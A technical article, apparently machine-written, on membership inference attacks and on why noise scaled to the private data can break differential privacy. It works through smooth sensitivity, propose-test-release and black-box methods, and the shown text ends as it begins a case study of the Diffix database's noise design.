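# Data-dependent noise in defences against membership inference, and when it breaks differential privacy

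## Membership inference, differential privacy and the choice of noise

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine, from a machine learning model's outputs, whether a given record was in the model's training data. The record might be a hospital discharge form, a list of purchases or a photograph. The attacker usually has the record already and wants to know only whether it was used in training. Revealing this can do real harm. For example, if a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a certain patient's record was used also learns the patient's diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave a similar example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, the paper that brought the attack to machine learning.

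One defence against membership inference is to add random noise to the model's answers. Several published defences choose the amount of noise separately for each query, based on the model's output. Methods that satisfy differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy for statistics and machine learning, usually set the noise using a bound that holds for every possible dataset, because a noise level computed from the private data can itself reveal the data. Some methods that adapt their noise to the data still satisfy the definition, but others leak private information.

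### The membership inference game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, describe the attack as a game. A referee draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it and flips a fair coin. The referee then picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or draws a fresh one from the population if it lands tails. Given the record and access to the model, the attacker must guess how the coin fell. Blind guessing is right half the time, so they score an attacker by advantage, which is twice the success rate minus one. Advantage also equals the true positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly identified as members). Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use a close variant in which each record in a fixed pool has a 50%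 chance of going into the training set.

An attacker can guess membership correctly more than half the time because a classifier responds differently to training records than to new ones. Training pushes the probability the classifier gives the correct class towards 100% on every training record, but raises it on other records only insofar as they resemble the training records. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, measured the gap on Purchase100, a benchmark of shopping records. Average confidence was more than 25 percentage points higher on training records than on test records. An attacker could use this gap to identify over 14% of the members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the non-members. Such overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training algorithm whose models generalise almost normally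 and still reveal exact membership to someone who knows how to query them, so a small gap between training and test accuracy does not show that a model is safe from membership inference.

The simplest attacks put a threshold on one number. A confidence attack calls a record a member if the model gives its correct class a high enough probability p. A loss attack does so if the loss, the quantity that training minimises, is low enough. For the usual loss, −log p, the two tests are equivalent. Shokri and colleagues used shadow models, which are imitations of the target. The attacker trains them and so knows which records they were trained on. The attacker then trains a second classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members, and applies it to the target. Against models built from 10,000 retail records, median accuracy was 94% for Google's cloud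 service and 74% for Amazon's.

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, but a low loss on an easy picture is very weak evidence that the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which corrects for this record by record. The attacker trains many shadow models, 256 in most of the paper's experiments, half with the target record ("in") and half without it ("out"). For each model, the attacker computes log(p/(1 − p)), a rescaling of the confidence p that makes the values roughly follow a bell curve, and then fits one curve to each half. The attacker then queries the real model and computes how much likelier its value is under the "in" curve than under the "out" curve. A version that needs less computation trains only the "out" models and checks whether the real model's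 confidence is suspiciously higher than theirs.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss attack found essentially none. Yet their overall accuracies were close, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss attack. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an attacker can confidently identify any individual member, which is what a person in the training set has reason to care about.

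The practical risk depends on the model and on how rare members are. With LiRA's CIFAR-10 rates, about 99% of accusations are correct when half the candidates are members, but only about 46% are when one candidate in a hundred is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) makes this point and also finds that ordinary measures against overfitting weaken LiRA significantly. Large language models also seem harder to attack. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA. In typical training, with one pass over the data, the area under the attack's ROC curve stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 with two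 passes over half the data.

A failed attack is evidence only about that attack, and a better one may succeed. A defender who wants a guarantee against future attacks needs a proof.

### Differential privacy and global sensitivity

Take a randomised procedure M that reads a dataset and releases something: a count, the weights of a model, a single prediction. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

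Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the output is nearly as likely with any one person's record as without it. The δ allows for rare failures, and setting it to zero gives the original, stricter definition. The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M and involve no assumption about where the data came from or what the attacker knows. The inequality also has to hold for all neighbouring pairs, including unlikely ones. A procedure without randomness therefore cannot satisfy it with δ = 0, unless it ignores its input. The definition is also closed under post-processing, which means that nothing anyone computes from the output alone can weaken the guarantee. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives official guidance on judging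 claims of this kind.

The basic method for choosing the noise is as old as the definition of differential privacy. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, an updated version of their 2006 paper) starts from the global sensitivity Δ of a query f, which is the most that f's value can change between any two neighbouring datasets. Δ depends only on the query, so anyone can calculate it without seeing any data. The Laplace mechanism then adds noise with density proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where the noise scale b is Δ/ε. This gives ε-differential privacy because moving the centre of the density by at most Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

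Suppose a hospital database holds 1,000 patients, of whom 120 have diabetes, and a researcher asks how many do. Adding, removing or altering one patient changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2, and it would be the same for a database of a million patients. The standard deviation is about 2.8, and the released number is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. Suppose a second database has one more diabetic patient, so its true count is 121, and the hospital releases the number 123. The density at 123 is about 0.056 under the first database and 0.092 under the second. Their ratio is e^0.5, or 1.65, which is the permitted maximum, and no other answer gives a larger ratio.

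Definitions of neighbouring datasets differ. Dwork and colleagues define neighbours by adding or removing one record, whereas their 2006 version defined them by replacing one. This difference can change ε by a factor of two, so a reported ε is hard to interpret unless the definition is stated.

Gaussian noise is the other standard choice. It needs a δ above zero, and it goes with sensitivity measured in a straight line, whereas the Laplace mechanism adds up the changes in each coordinate. The difference matters for long vectors: a person who shifts each of 100 counts by 1 moves the whole vector by 100 on the Laplace measure and by 10 on the Gaussian one. The classical formula, which Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, restate, sets the standard deviation to

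σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

For the diabetes count, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, this comes to about 9.7, more than three times the Laplace figure, so Gaussian noise is a poor choice for releasing a single number. Balle and Wang also replaced the formula with an exact condition, which reduced the noise variance by at least a third in their experiments.

Privacy loss adds up over answers, a property called basic composition. If one release has privacy loss ε₁ and a second on the same data has ε₂, the pair has at most ε₁ + ε₂, and any δs also add. Dwork and colleagues prove that this holds even when an adversary picks each question after reading the earlier answers, provided that the data holder stops before the total passes a fixed budget. Without a budget, an attacker can average the noise away. The average of a hundred fresh answers to the diabetes question, each with ε =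 0.5, is typically within 0.3 of the true count. The total ε is then 50, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

### The limit on the attacker

Differential privacy translates directly into the membership game. Let D and D′ differ in the target record, and let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "member". The definition then gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

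The outputs on which the attacker answers "non-member" obey the same inequality with the roles swapped. Adding the two and solving for the average gives, for an attacker who faces a fair coin,

success rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) states the same limit in terms of advantage, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), and credits it to Kairouz and co-authors. Zhu and colleagues calculate that (1, 10^-5)-differential privacy caps the success rate at 73.11%, and (0.1, 10^-5) caps it at 52.50%. The cap holds against an attacker who knows the whole algorithm and every record except the one in question. It is much tighter than the limit Yeom and colleagues prove for δ = 0, an advantage of at most e^ε − 1, which is uninformative at ε = 1 because it equals 1.72 and advantage cannot exceed 1.

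At low false positive rates, the first inequality gives the tighter bound. Under (1, 10^-5)-differential privacy, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members. At the same false positive rate, LiRA identified 8.4% of members when attacking undefended CIFAR-10 models.

This guarantee weakens as ε grows. Kulynych and colleagues report that practitioners commonly choose a value between 2 and 10 for machine learning. At ε = 2 the cap is 88%, and at ε = 10 it is 99.995%. Real attacks may well fall far short of the cap, but that extra protection comes from something other than the theorem.

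### What the noise may depend on

So far we have taken the noise scale as given. In practice, someone computes it, and whether the differential privacy proof still applies depends on which inputs they use.

A defence can vary its noise widely from one query to the next and keep its differential privacy guarantee if the noise scale depends only on public facts, such as the wording of the query, its global sensitivity, the chosen ε and the number of queries allowed. An attacker can work out the scale from these facts alone, so it reveals nothing about anyone in the data. Dwork and colleagues argue similarly that a server that stops answering once the sensitivity of the questions passes a threshold reveals nothing by refusing, since the user could have computed that too.

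The choice of noise may also depend on answers already released. A hospital that has published a noisy count of 123 may use that count to decide how much noise to add to its next answer, because the attacker has it too. Composition covers this, provided that each earlier answer was differentially private and its ε is included in the total.

When the noise scale depends on the private data, the attacker cannot compute it in advance, so each answer carries information in both its value and how noisy it is. Suppose the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1 when the true count of diabetics is 120 or less, and of scale 2 when it is higher. Always using scale 1 would give ε = 1, and always using scale 2 would give ε = 0.5, but switching between them breaks both guarantees. A released answer of 140 is about 18,000 times more likely when the true count is 121 than when it is 120, and under ε = 1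 the ratio should never exceed 2.72. No larger ε fixes this, because the ratio keeps growing for answers further above the true count. An answer of 140 or more is rare, with a chance of about 4 in 100,000 even at a count of 121, and δ allows for rare events, so it may be possible to prove some (ε, δ) guarantee for a rule like this. The proof would have to cover the whole rule and every pair of neighbouring datasets, so quoting the ε for each scale separately is not enough.

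A trained model's output on a public query should be treated as private data, because it depends on the training set as well as the query. This is true even if the attacker chooses the query, such as a photograph from their own phone. The model's scores can be written as f(D, x), where D is the private training set and x is the public query. Retraining the model without one record changes the scores, sometimes by a lot if x is that record, and LiRA works by detecting this change. A defence that sets its noise scale from the model's confidence therefore computes that scale from D, even if its code never reads the training data directly.

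The exception is a model trained with differential privacy, because the guarantee then covers its weights and, by post-processing, anything the owner later does with its outputs. Most of the defences discussed here start from a model trained without differential privacy and protect only its outputs.

Fixing the noise in advance requires a bound on how far f(D, x) can change, and nobody has a useful one for modern neural networks. Zhu and colleagues note that computing sensitivity tightly is NP-hard in general, and that tight bounds for predictions exist only for restricted, well-behaved learners such as convex ones. A crude bound is always available, since a probability cannot change by more than 1. But with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the Laplace scale is 10 on a number between 0 and 1, and that protects only a single answer. Fixed noise of this size is safe but makes the output useless, so it is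 understandable that designers look at the actual output instead.

An upper bound on global sensitivity that does not depend on the data is enough to guarantee differential privacy when the noise is scaled to it in the ways given above. Such a bound is not necessary, though people often state the result as if it were. A mechanism whose noise depends on the data can satisfy the same definition if the proof covers both the choice of noise and the answer. Dwork and colleagues remark that later research found data-dependent distortion is often much more powerful. One of their examples is smooth sensitivity, which scales the noise to how much f varies near the actual dataset, measured cautiously enough that the scale does not reveal the dataset. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) describes wrappers that explore datasets close to the real one and need the analyst to supply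 only the function and its range, not its sensitivity.

Balle and Wang's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so anyone who adds Gaussian noise of a single fixed size to f must calibrate it to the global sensitivity, even when f varies little near the actual data. To use less noise, a designer has to change f or let the noise vary with the data, and in the second case must prove that the variation preserves differential privacy.

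## The median: noise scaled to the actual data

In *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, an expanded version of a 2007 conference paper, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) gave what they believe is the first formal analysis of how data-dependent noise affects privacy. Their leading example is the median, for which global sensitivity is a poor guide to how much noise to add. Suppose a dataset has an odd number of values between 0 and a maximum Λ. If every value is either 0 or Λ and there is one more zero than Λs, the median is 0, and changing a single zero to Λ moves the median to Λ. The global sensitivity is therefore Λ, and Laplace noise of scale Λ/ε is large enough to obscure the median.

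Most real datasets are nowhere near that case. In a list of 1,001 incomes, the middle three may lie within a few dollars of each other, and changing one record can shift the median by only one place in the sorted list. Local sensitivity measures this. For a function f and a dataset D, it is

LS(D) = the maximum of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbours D′ of D.

Global sensitivity is the largest value that LS takes over all datasets. For the median x_m of sorted values, LS(D) is the larger of the gaps x_m − x_(m−1) and x_(m+1) − x_m. Using LS(D) in place of Λ, and so adding Laplace noise of scale LS(D)/ε, does not in general give ε-differential privacy.

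### Two datasets with the same median

Nissim and colleagues use a pair of neighbouring datasets, which can have as few as five records each, to show why this fails. Suppose five people each owe between 0 and Λ. In dataset D the debts are 0, 0, 0, 0 and Λ. In D′ they are 0, 0, 0, Λ and Λ. Only the fourth person's debt differs, and both medians are 0.

In D the local sensitivity is 0, because at least three zeros remain whichever debt changes. In D′ it is Λ, because raising one of the three zeros to Λ raises the median to Λ. The rule therefore adds no noise to the answer for D and a great deal to the answer for D′, so the dataset is D if the released number is exactly 0 and D′ otherwise. An attacker who knows every debt except the fourth can learn it from one answer, even though the true median is the same in both datasets.

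Raising ε does not help. Let S be the set of all non-zero answers. D produces an answer in S with probability 0 and D′ does so with probability 1, so the definition of differential privacy requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

Since ε only multiplies a zero, δ has to be 1, and with δ = 1 the definition permits anything.

*Differentially Private Computation of the Gini Index for Income Inequality* (2025) gives a shorter reason for rejecting the rule. Differential privacy assumes the noise parameters are public, and publishing the scale would reveal the local sensitivity. As the example of the five debts shows, keeping the scale secret is no defence, because the attacker can infer it from the answer.

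### One true answer, two noise scales

A designer could patch the rule by always adding at least a little noise, so that no answer is ever exact. This removes the certainty but not the problem. Suppose two neighbouring datasets both have a true answer of 0, and the rule adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the first and variance 2 to the second. The densities of the released number z are

p₁(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) and p₂(z) = e^(−z²/4) / √(4π),

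and the log likelihood ratio is

ln(p₂(z)/p₁(z)) = z²/4 − ½ ln 2.

An answer of 6 is about 5,700 times more likely under the second dataset than under the first. As with the hospital's two Laplace scales, the ratio grows without limit, so the rule cannot satisfy pure differential privacy (δ = 0).

It does satisfy the definition for some δ above zero. At ε = 1, the smallest δ that works comes from the answers whose ratio exceeds e, which are those with |z| above 2.32. The second dataset produces such an answer 10.1% of the time and the first 2.0% of the time, so

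δ = 0.1008 − e · 0.0203 ≈ 0.046.

The usual target for δ is near 10^-5, about 4,600 times smaller than 0.046. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset, and insists that it be negligible. A data holder who published every record with probability 4.6%, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition at δ = 0.046. These two Gaussians need an ε of about 8.7 to bring δ down to 10^-5, and that ε caps a membership attacker's success rate at 99.98%.

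From a single answer, the attacker can correctly guess which dataset produced it at most 58% of the time. With a hundred answers, each with fresh noise, the attacker can estimate the variance and guess correctly about 99% of the time. If the data holder had used the same variance for both datasets, the answers would have had identical distributions and the attacker could not have told the datasets apart.

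The gap also causes problems for the accounting methods that modern systems use. Rényi differential privacy bounds an average of the likelihood ratio raised to a power, which is set by an order α above 1, and its bounds add up over many answers. *DP-S4S* (Qiu, Xiao and Yang, 2026) restates the formula for two Gaussians with different variances. For variance 2 against variance 1, the privacy loss is finite only when α is below 2, and converting any of these finite orders back to δ = 10^-5 gives an ε above 11.5.

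### Smooth sensitivity

The repair that Nissim and colleagues propose is to let the noise scale follow the data, but slowly. They replace local sensitivity with a β-smooth upper bound, which is a function B satisfying two conditions:

- B(D) ≥ LS(D) for every dataset D
- B(D) ≤ e^β · B(D′) for every pair of neighbours D and D′

The first condition ensures that there is enough noise to hide the change in f. The second ensures that the noise scale itself barely changes when one record does. Global sensitivity satisfies both with β = 0, since it never changes at all, but it is usually far larger than necessary. The smallest function that satisfies them is the smooth sensitivity,

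S*(D) = the maximum of LS(D″) · e^(−β·d(D, D″)) over all datasets D″,

where d counts the records in which D and D″ differ. In words, it looks at the local sensitivity of every possible dataset and discounts each one by how many records would have to change to get there.

S* is smooth because moving from D to a neighbour changes every distance by at most 1, and so changes every term by at most a factor of e^β. It is the smallest smooth upper bound because any such bound B must be at least LS(D″) at D″ and can shrink by at most a factor of e^β with each step from there back to D.

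For the five debts, S*(D′) is Λ and S*(D) is Λ · e^(−β), because D is one change away from D′. Both answers now carry heavy noise at nearly the same scale. A dataset of 1,001 zeros also has a local sensitivity of 0, like D, but someone would have to change 500 records before one more change could move the median. With β = 0.02, its smooth sensitivity is about 0.00005Λ. So the method reduces noise substantially only when many records would have to change before one more could move the median far.

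The proof that this is private separates two effects of moving from D to a neighbour D′: the centre of the released distribution shifts and its width changes. Nissim and colleagues call a noise distribution Z admissible, for parameters α and β, if it tolerates each effect at a cost of ε/2 and δ/2. For every set S of values:

- **Sliding:** Pr[Z ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε/2) · Pr[Z ∈ S + t] + δ/2, for any shift t of size at most α
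- **Dilation:** Pr[Z ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε/2) · Pr[Z ∈ e^λ · S] + δ/2, for any λ between −β and β

The data holder releases f(D) + (B(D)/α) · Z. Between neighbours, f changes by at most LS(D), which is at most B(D). Dividing by the noise scale B(D)/α gives a shift of at most α, which the sliding condition covers. The scale changes by at most a factor of e^β in either direction, which the dilation condition covers. Each condition contributes a factor of e^(ε/2), and their product is e^ε.

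The δ terms add up to more than the paper's δ. The second δ/2 is multiplied by e^(ε/2), so the total is (δ/2)(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 0.5 this is 14% more than δ, which a user can compensate for by starting with a slightly smaller value.

The exact noise scale must stay private, because publishing it would undo the protection. But its logarithm changes by at most β between neighbouring datasets, so the data holder can release a noisy version of the scale with very little privacy loss. This tells users roughly how accurate their answer is. A later section describes PATE, a method for training on private labels that applies the same idea to a privacy loss computed from the data.

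### What the median gains

Suppose n values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gap next to the median is 1/n. Someone who changes k records can open a gap of at most (k + 1)/n beside it, so

S*(D) = the maximum over k of e^(−βk) · (k + 1)/n.

As k increases, the discount eventually shrinks faster than k + 1 grows, so their product peaks near k = 1/β. Nissim and colleagues take β to be of the order of ε, which makes S* at most about 1/(εn) and the noise about 1/(ε²n). Noise based on global sensitivity would be 1/ε, which is larger than the whole range of the data for any ε below 1. The improvement is a factor of εn, which grows with the size of the dataset.

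The constants depend on the shape of the noise. For pure differential privacy, the paper gives a method that draws noise from the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + z²), and scales it by 6·S*/ε, with β = ε/6. Laplace noise gives a guarantee with δ above zero, using a scale of 2·S*/ε and a β of at most ε/(2 ln(2/δ)).

Laplace noise scaled to global sensitivity needs no δ, but it needs one here because of the dilation condition. When the scales of two Laplace densities differ by a factor e^β, their log-ratio grows roughly as β|z| and exceeds any bound for large enough |z|. The δ covers the probability of those distant answers. Laplace noise exceeds ln(2/δ) scale units with probability δ/2, and up to that point the log-ratio stays below β · ln(2/δ), which is ε/2 for the β above.

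With δ = 0, the ratio has to stay bounded however large z gets, so the noise must have heavy tails. If the density is e^(−g(z)), then g can rise by no more than about ε each time z grows by a factor e^β. So g grows no faster than (ε/β) · ln z, and the density falls no faster than a power of z. Laplace and Gaussian densities fall exponentially or faster, so pure differential privacy excludes both. The Cauchy density falls as 1/z², which is slow enough.

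The table gives the results for 10,001 evenly spaced values, with ε = 0.5 and, for guarantees that use δ, δ = 10^-5. "Permitted change" is how much the noise scale may differ between neighbouring datasets.

| Noise | Guarantee | Permitted change | Noise scale | 95% of errors below | 99.9% of errors below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, global sensitivity | pure | none | 2 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Cauchy, smooth sensitivity | pure | 8.7% | 0.0058 | 0.073 | 3.7 |
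| Laplace, smooth sensitivity | δ = 10^-5 | 2.1% | 0.0073 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Gaussian, smooth sensitivity | δ = 10^-5 | 0.95% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Cauchy noise has the smallest scale and a small typical error, but one answer in a thousand is off by more than 3.7, on data that run from 0 to 1. Laplace noise avoids such large errors but requires a nonzero δ. Gaussian noise does badly for a single number, as it does with global sensitivity.

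Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, point out that noise with polynomial tails may be tolerable for one statistic but easily gives inaccurate answers when an analyst asks for many. They used an intermediate relaxation, concentrated differential privacy, which is stricter than allowing a δ and still adds up well over many releases. One of their three proposals multiplies a Laplace variable by e^(σY), where Y is a standard Gaussian. Multiplying this noise by e^β only adds β to the Gaussian exponent σY, and concentrated differential privacy handles small shifts of a Gaussian well. The tails are heavier than Laplace tails but lighter than any polynomial tail. Plain Gaussian noise scaled to smooth sensitivity satisfies only a truncated version of concentrated differential privacy.

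*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey of the field, describes smooth sensitivity as still the main route to data-adaptive methods with pure differential privacy. The limits it lists include heavy tails, poor behaviour for answers with many dimensions, and the lack of precise Rényi accounting. Qiu and colleagues have since developed a Gaussian mechanism with a privacy guarantee at a chosen Rényi order. Their proof has the same structure as the older one, requiring that the noise be large enough to hide the shift in the answer and that the noise scales for neighbouring datasets have a ratio close to 1.

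### How little the scale may move

For an answer with d dimensions, such as a classifier's d class scores, the permitted change shrinks. Changing the width of Gaussian noise by a factor e^λ changes the log likelihood by up to about |λ| · ‖Z‖², where ‖Z‖² is the squared length of the noise vector, and this length grows with d. The exact condition in Lemma 2.10 of Nissim and colleagues is β = ε/(2ρ), where ρ is the value that ‖Z‖² exceeds with probability δ/2. The lemma then offers a formula that avoids computing ρ:

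β = ε / (4(d + ln(2/δ))).

With d = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, this gives β = 0.0056, so altering one record can change the noise scale by at most 0.56%. Doubling the variance, as in the example of the two Gaussians, increases the scale by 41%, more than 70 times as much.

The proof of the lemma does not quite support this formula. It bounds ρ by 2d + 4 ln(2/δ), which is 68.8 here, and substituting that bound gives

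β = ε / (4(d + 2 ln(2/δ))),

or a permitted change of 0.36%. The printed formula has lost a factor of 2 in front of the logarithm. In this example the slip does no harm, since the true value of ρ, from the chi-squared distribution, is about 43.0 and allows 0.58%. For smaller δ the printed formula does exceed what the exact condition allows. With ten dimensions, this happens once δ falls below about 2.5 × 10^-7. The printed constants have travelled, and *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) states them as a theorem. Anyone who needs the Gaussian version can avoid the question by computing ρ directly.

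A second difficulty is computing S*, because it is defined over every possible dataset. For the median, a formula gives S* in on the order of n log n steps. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026), which applies smooth sensitivity to official-style income statistics, describes the general procedure: replace every subset of k records with every possible set of alternative values, compute the local sensitivity each time, and repeat for every k. For some functions, computing S* is NP-hard. An approximation is enough, but only if it is itself a smooth upper bound, because an estimate that jumps between neighbouring datasets brings back the original leak.

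*Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) also notes that smooth sensitivity can be computed only when the possible values are bounded, and a loose bound can add a lot of noise. The discount e^(−βk) shrinks exponentially, but an exponentially distant extreme value can cancel it out. Dwork and Lei's *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009) makes this criticism of the median, for which one such outlier can produce enormous noise even when the dataset's local sensitivity is 0.

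### Propose-test-release

Dwork and Lei's own repair, propose-test-release, chooses a noise scale first and then checks whether the data are suitable for it. In its simplest general form it has four steps:

1. Propose a bound b on the local sensitivity, without looking at the private data.
2. Count how many records would have to change to turn D into a dataset with local sensitivity above b. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this count.
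3. If the noisy count is at most ln(1/δ)/ε, refuse to answer and stop.
4. Otherwise release f(D) plus Laplace noise of scale b/ε.

The second step is essential because local sensitivity can jump from 0 to Λ when one record changes, while the distance from D to the nearest bad dataset changes by at most 1. Vadhan gives distance to a fixed set of datasets as a standard example of a query with global sensitivity 1, so ordinary Laplace noise protects it. The decision to answer or refuse depends only on this noisy distance, so it uses ε of the privacy budget.

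If the local sensitivity of D is at most b, f changes by no more than b between D and any neighbour, so step 4 adds another ε to the privacy loss. If the local sensitivity exceeds b, the distance in step 2 is 0, and the test passes only when the Laplace noise is above ln(1/δ)/ε, which happens with probability δ/2. The whole procedure is therefore (2ε, δ)-differentially private.

With ε = 0.5 for each stage and δ = 10^-5, the noisy count must exceed 23. For the two sets of five debts, and any b below Λ, the distance is 1 for D and 0 for D′, so the test passes with probability 0.0008% and 0.0005% respectively. The attacker almost always sees a refusal and learns very little from it. For the dataset of 1,001 zeros, the distance is 500 and the test almost always passes. The noise in the answer is then as small as b/ε.

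This method cannot give pure differential privacy, whatever threshold the data holder sets. As Bun and Steinke explain, there is always some chance that the test passes when it should not, and δ has to account for that chance. The method also requires more than low local sensitivity, because the dataset must be far enough inside the low-sensitivity region for the noisy count to exceed the threshold.

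Dwork and Lei's algorithm for the median shows one way to choose a sensible b. It first uses a separate test and release to make a private estimate, s, of the interquartile range, which is the distance between the points a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted data. The algorithm then divides the number line into bins of width s/n^(1/3), counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin, and adds noise to the count. If the noisy count is below a threshold, the algorithm returns nothing. Otherwise, it releases the median with Laplace noise matched to the bin width. The threshold grows as the square of ln n and is about 87 records for n = 10,001.

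A median at the edge of a bin would fail this test merely because of where the bins fall, so the algorithm tries again with the bins shifted by half a width. The complete procedure is (6ε, δ)-differentially private, with a δ that shrinks faster than any inverse power of n. Dwork and Lei also prove that, for data drawn from a reasonably smooth distribution, the probability of getting no answer becomes negligible as n grows. They regard a refusal as informative, because a statistic that one person can move a long way may not describe the data very well.

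### Models and other functions of unknown sensitivity

Smooth bounds are much harder to compute for a trained model's prediction than for a median, because the function f includes the whole of training. Researchers have recently begun to compute them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does so for classifiers, using methods from formal verification. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains the procedure and extends it to models that predict a number.

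Training limits the influence of each record on each update. The method assumes that k unknown records always push the model's parameters as far as that limit allows, in the worst direction, and tracks the range of parameters that could result. Running a query through the whole range shows whether changing k records could change the predicted label. If the method rules this out for every k up to a large number, the smooth sensitivity is very small. With β = 1/3, for example, the bound on smooth sensitivity for a label that is safe against 20 changes is roughly e^(−20/3), or 0.001, compared with a global sensitivity of 1.

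*Abstract Gradient Training* reports bounds several orders of magnitude below global sensitivity for predictions far from the decision boundary, where the predicted label switches. Close to the boundary, a few records could switch the label, so the bound helps little. On a standard dataset of Californian house prices, Ghitu and Wicker's version improved on a global-sensitivity baseline by several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that their bounds cover a narrower set of models than other private training methods do. The work still weakens the case for guessing a noise level when global sensitivity is useless, at least for models small enough to analyse this way.

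Another line of research treats f as a black box, a program that the data holder can run but not analyse. Smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release are of little use here, since both would require running f on an enormous number of hypothetical datasets. Sens-o-Matic, the main tool in *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions*, runs f only on the real dataset and on versions of it with up to λ records removed, where λ is of the order of 1/ε times a logarithm. It is differentially private for every f, and its error is at most the largest change in f that removing λ records can cause.

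Considering only removals can greatly reduce the measured sensitivity. If incomes have no upper limit, adding one person can change the average by any amount, so its local sensitivity is infinite. Removing 50 of 10,000 real incomes changes the average by at most 0.5% of the range between the lowest and the highest. However, the number of times the program has to run can grow as n^λ, which is 10^200 runs for 10,000 records and λ = 50.

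An older method from Nissim and colleagues, sample-and-aggregate, needs very few runs. It splits the data into separate parts, runs f on each and combines the results privately. One person's record affects only one part. But each run uses only a small share of the data, so the results are less accurate.

Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, found a range of options between these extremes. Suppose f trains a classifier and returns its label, 0 or 1, for one fixed query, and the privacy parameters require protection against t = 20 altered records. Sample-and-aggregate trains 21 models, each on a 21st of the data. One of the new schemes splits the data into 22 parts and trains a model on every pair of parts. This takes 231 models, but each is trained on an 11th of the data, nearly twice as much as in sample-and-aggregate.

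Each part now affects 21 of the 231 labels, so a simple noisy vote would not be private enough. The scheme instead counts the fewest parts someone would have to delete to remove every model that answered 1. This number is 0 if all the models answered 0, and at least 21 if they all answered 1. Changing one person's record changes it by at most 1, so a small, fixed amount of Laplace noise protects it. Finding the exact number is computationally hard in general, but Steinke and Steinke report that other researchers produced a polynomial-time method in 2026 for functions that only increase as records are added.

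They also prove that the trade-off is close to the best possible. Without any knowledge of f, a private method must either leave a large share of the data out of each run or use a number of runs that quickly becomes impractical. At the far end of their range, where each run leaves out only 20 records, a dataset of 1,000 records would require training about 3 × 10^41 models.

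## Diffix: a commercial database whose noise gave away its records

Diffix is a program that sits between an analyst and a database and adds noise to the answers. The German start-up Aircloak developed it with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, sold it, and reported working with Telefónica, DZ Bank and Cisco. In *When the Signal is in the Noise* (2019), Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues showed that an analyst could use the noise to learn private facts about individuals. They believe theirs was the first attack to exploit data-dependent noise in a deployed system. Nissim and colleagues had described the danger of such noise in theory twelve years earlier.

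### Two kinds of noise

The attack uses counting queries, which count the people who satisfy a list of conditions, such as "age = 40" and "department = computing". For each condition, Diffix adds two random numbers to the true count, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

For each condition in a query, Diffix adds two random numbers to the answer. The first, called static noise, comes from a generator seeded with the text of the condition and a secret value. The same seed always produces the same number, so "age = 40" contributes the same static noise to every query that contains it. The seed for the second, called dynamic noise, also includes the user IDs of everyone who matches the whole query, so this noise repeats only if both the condition and the set of matching people are the same. Diffix's makers call this design sticky noise. A query with h conditions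 has 2h of these numbers in its answer, so the total noise has variance 2h.

Diffix also suppresses small counts. It withholds the answer if the true count is below a noisy threshold that averages 4.

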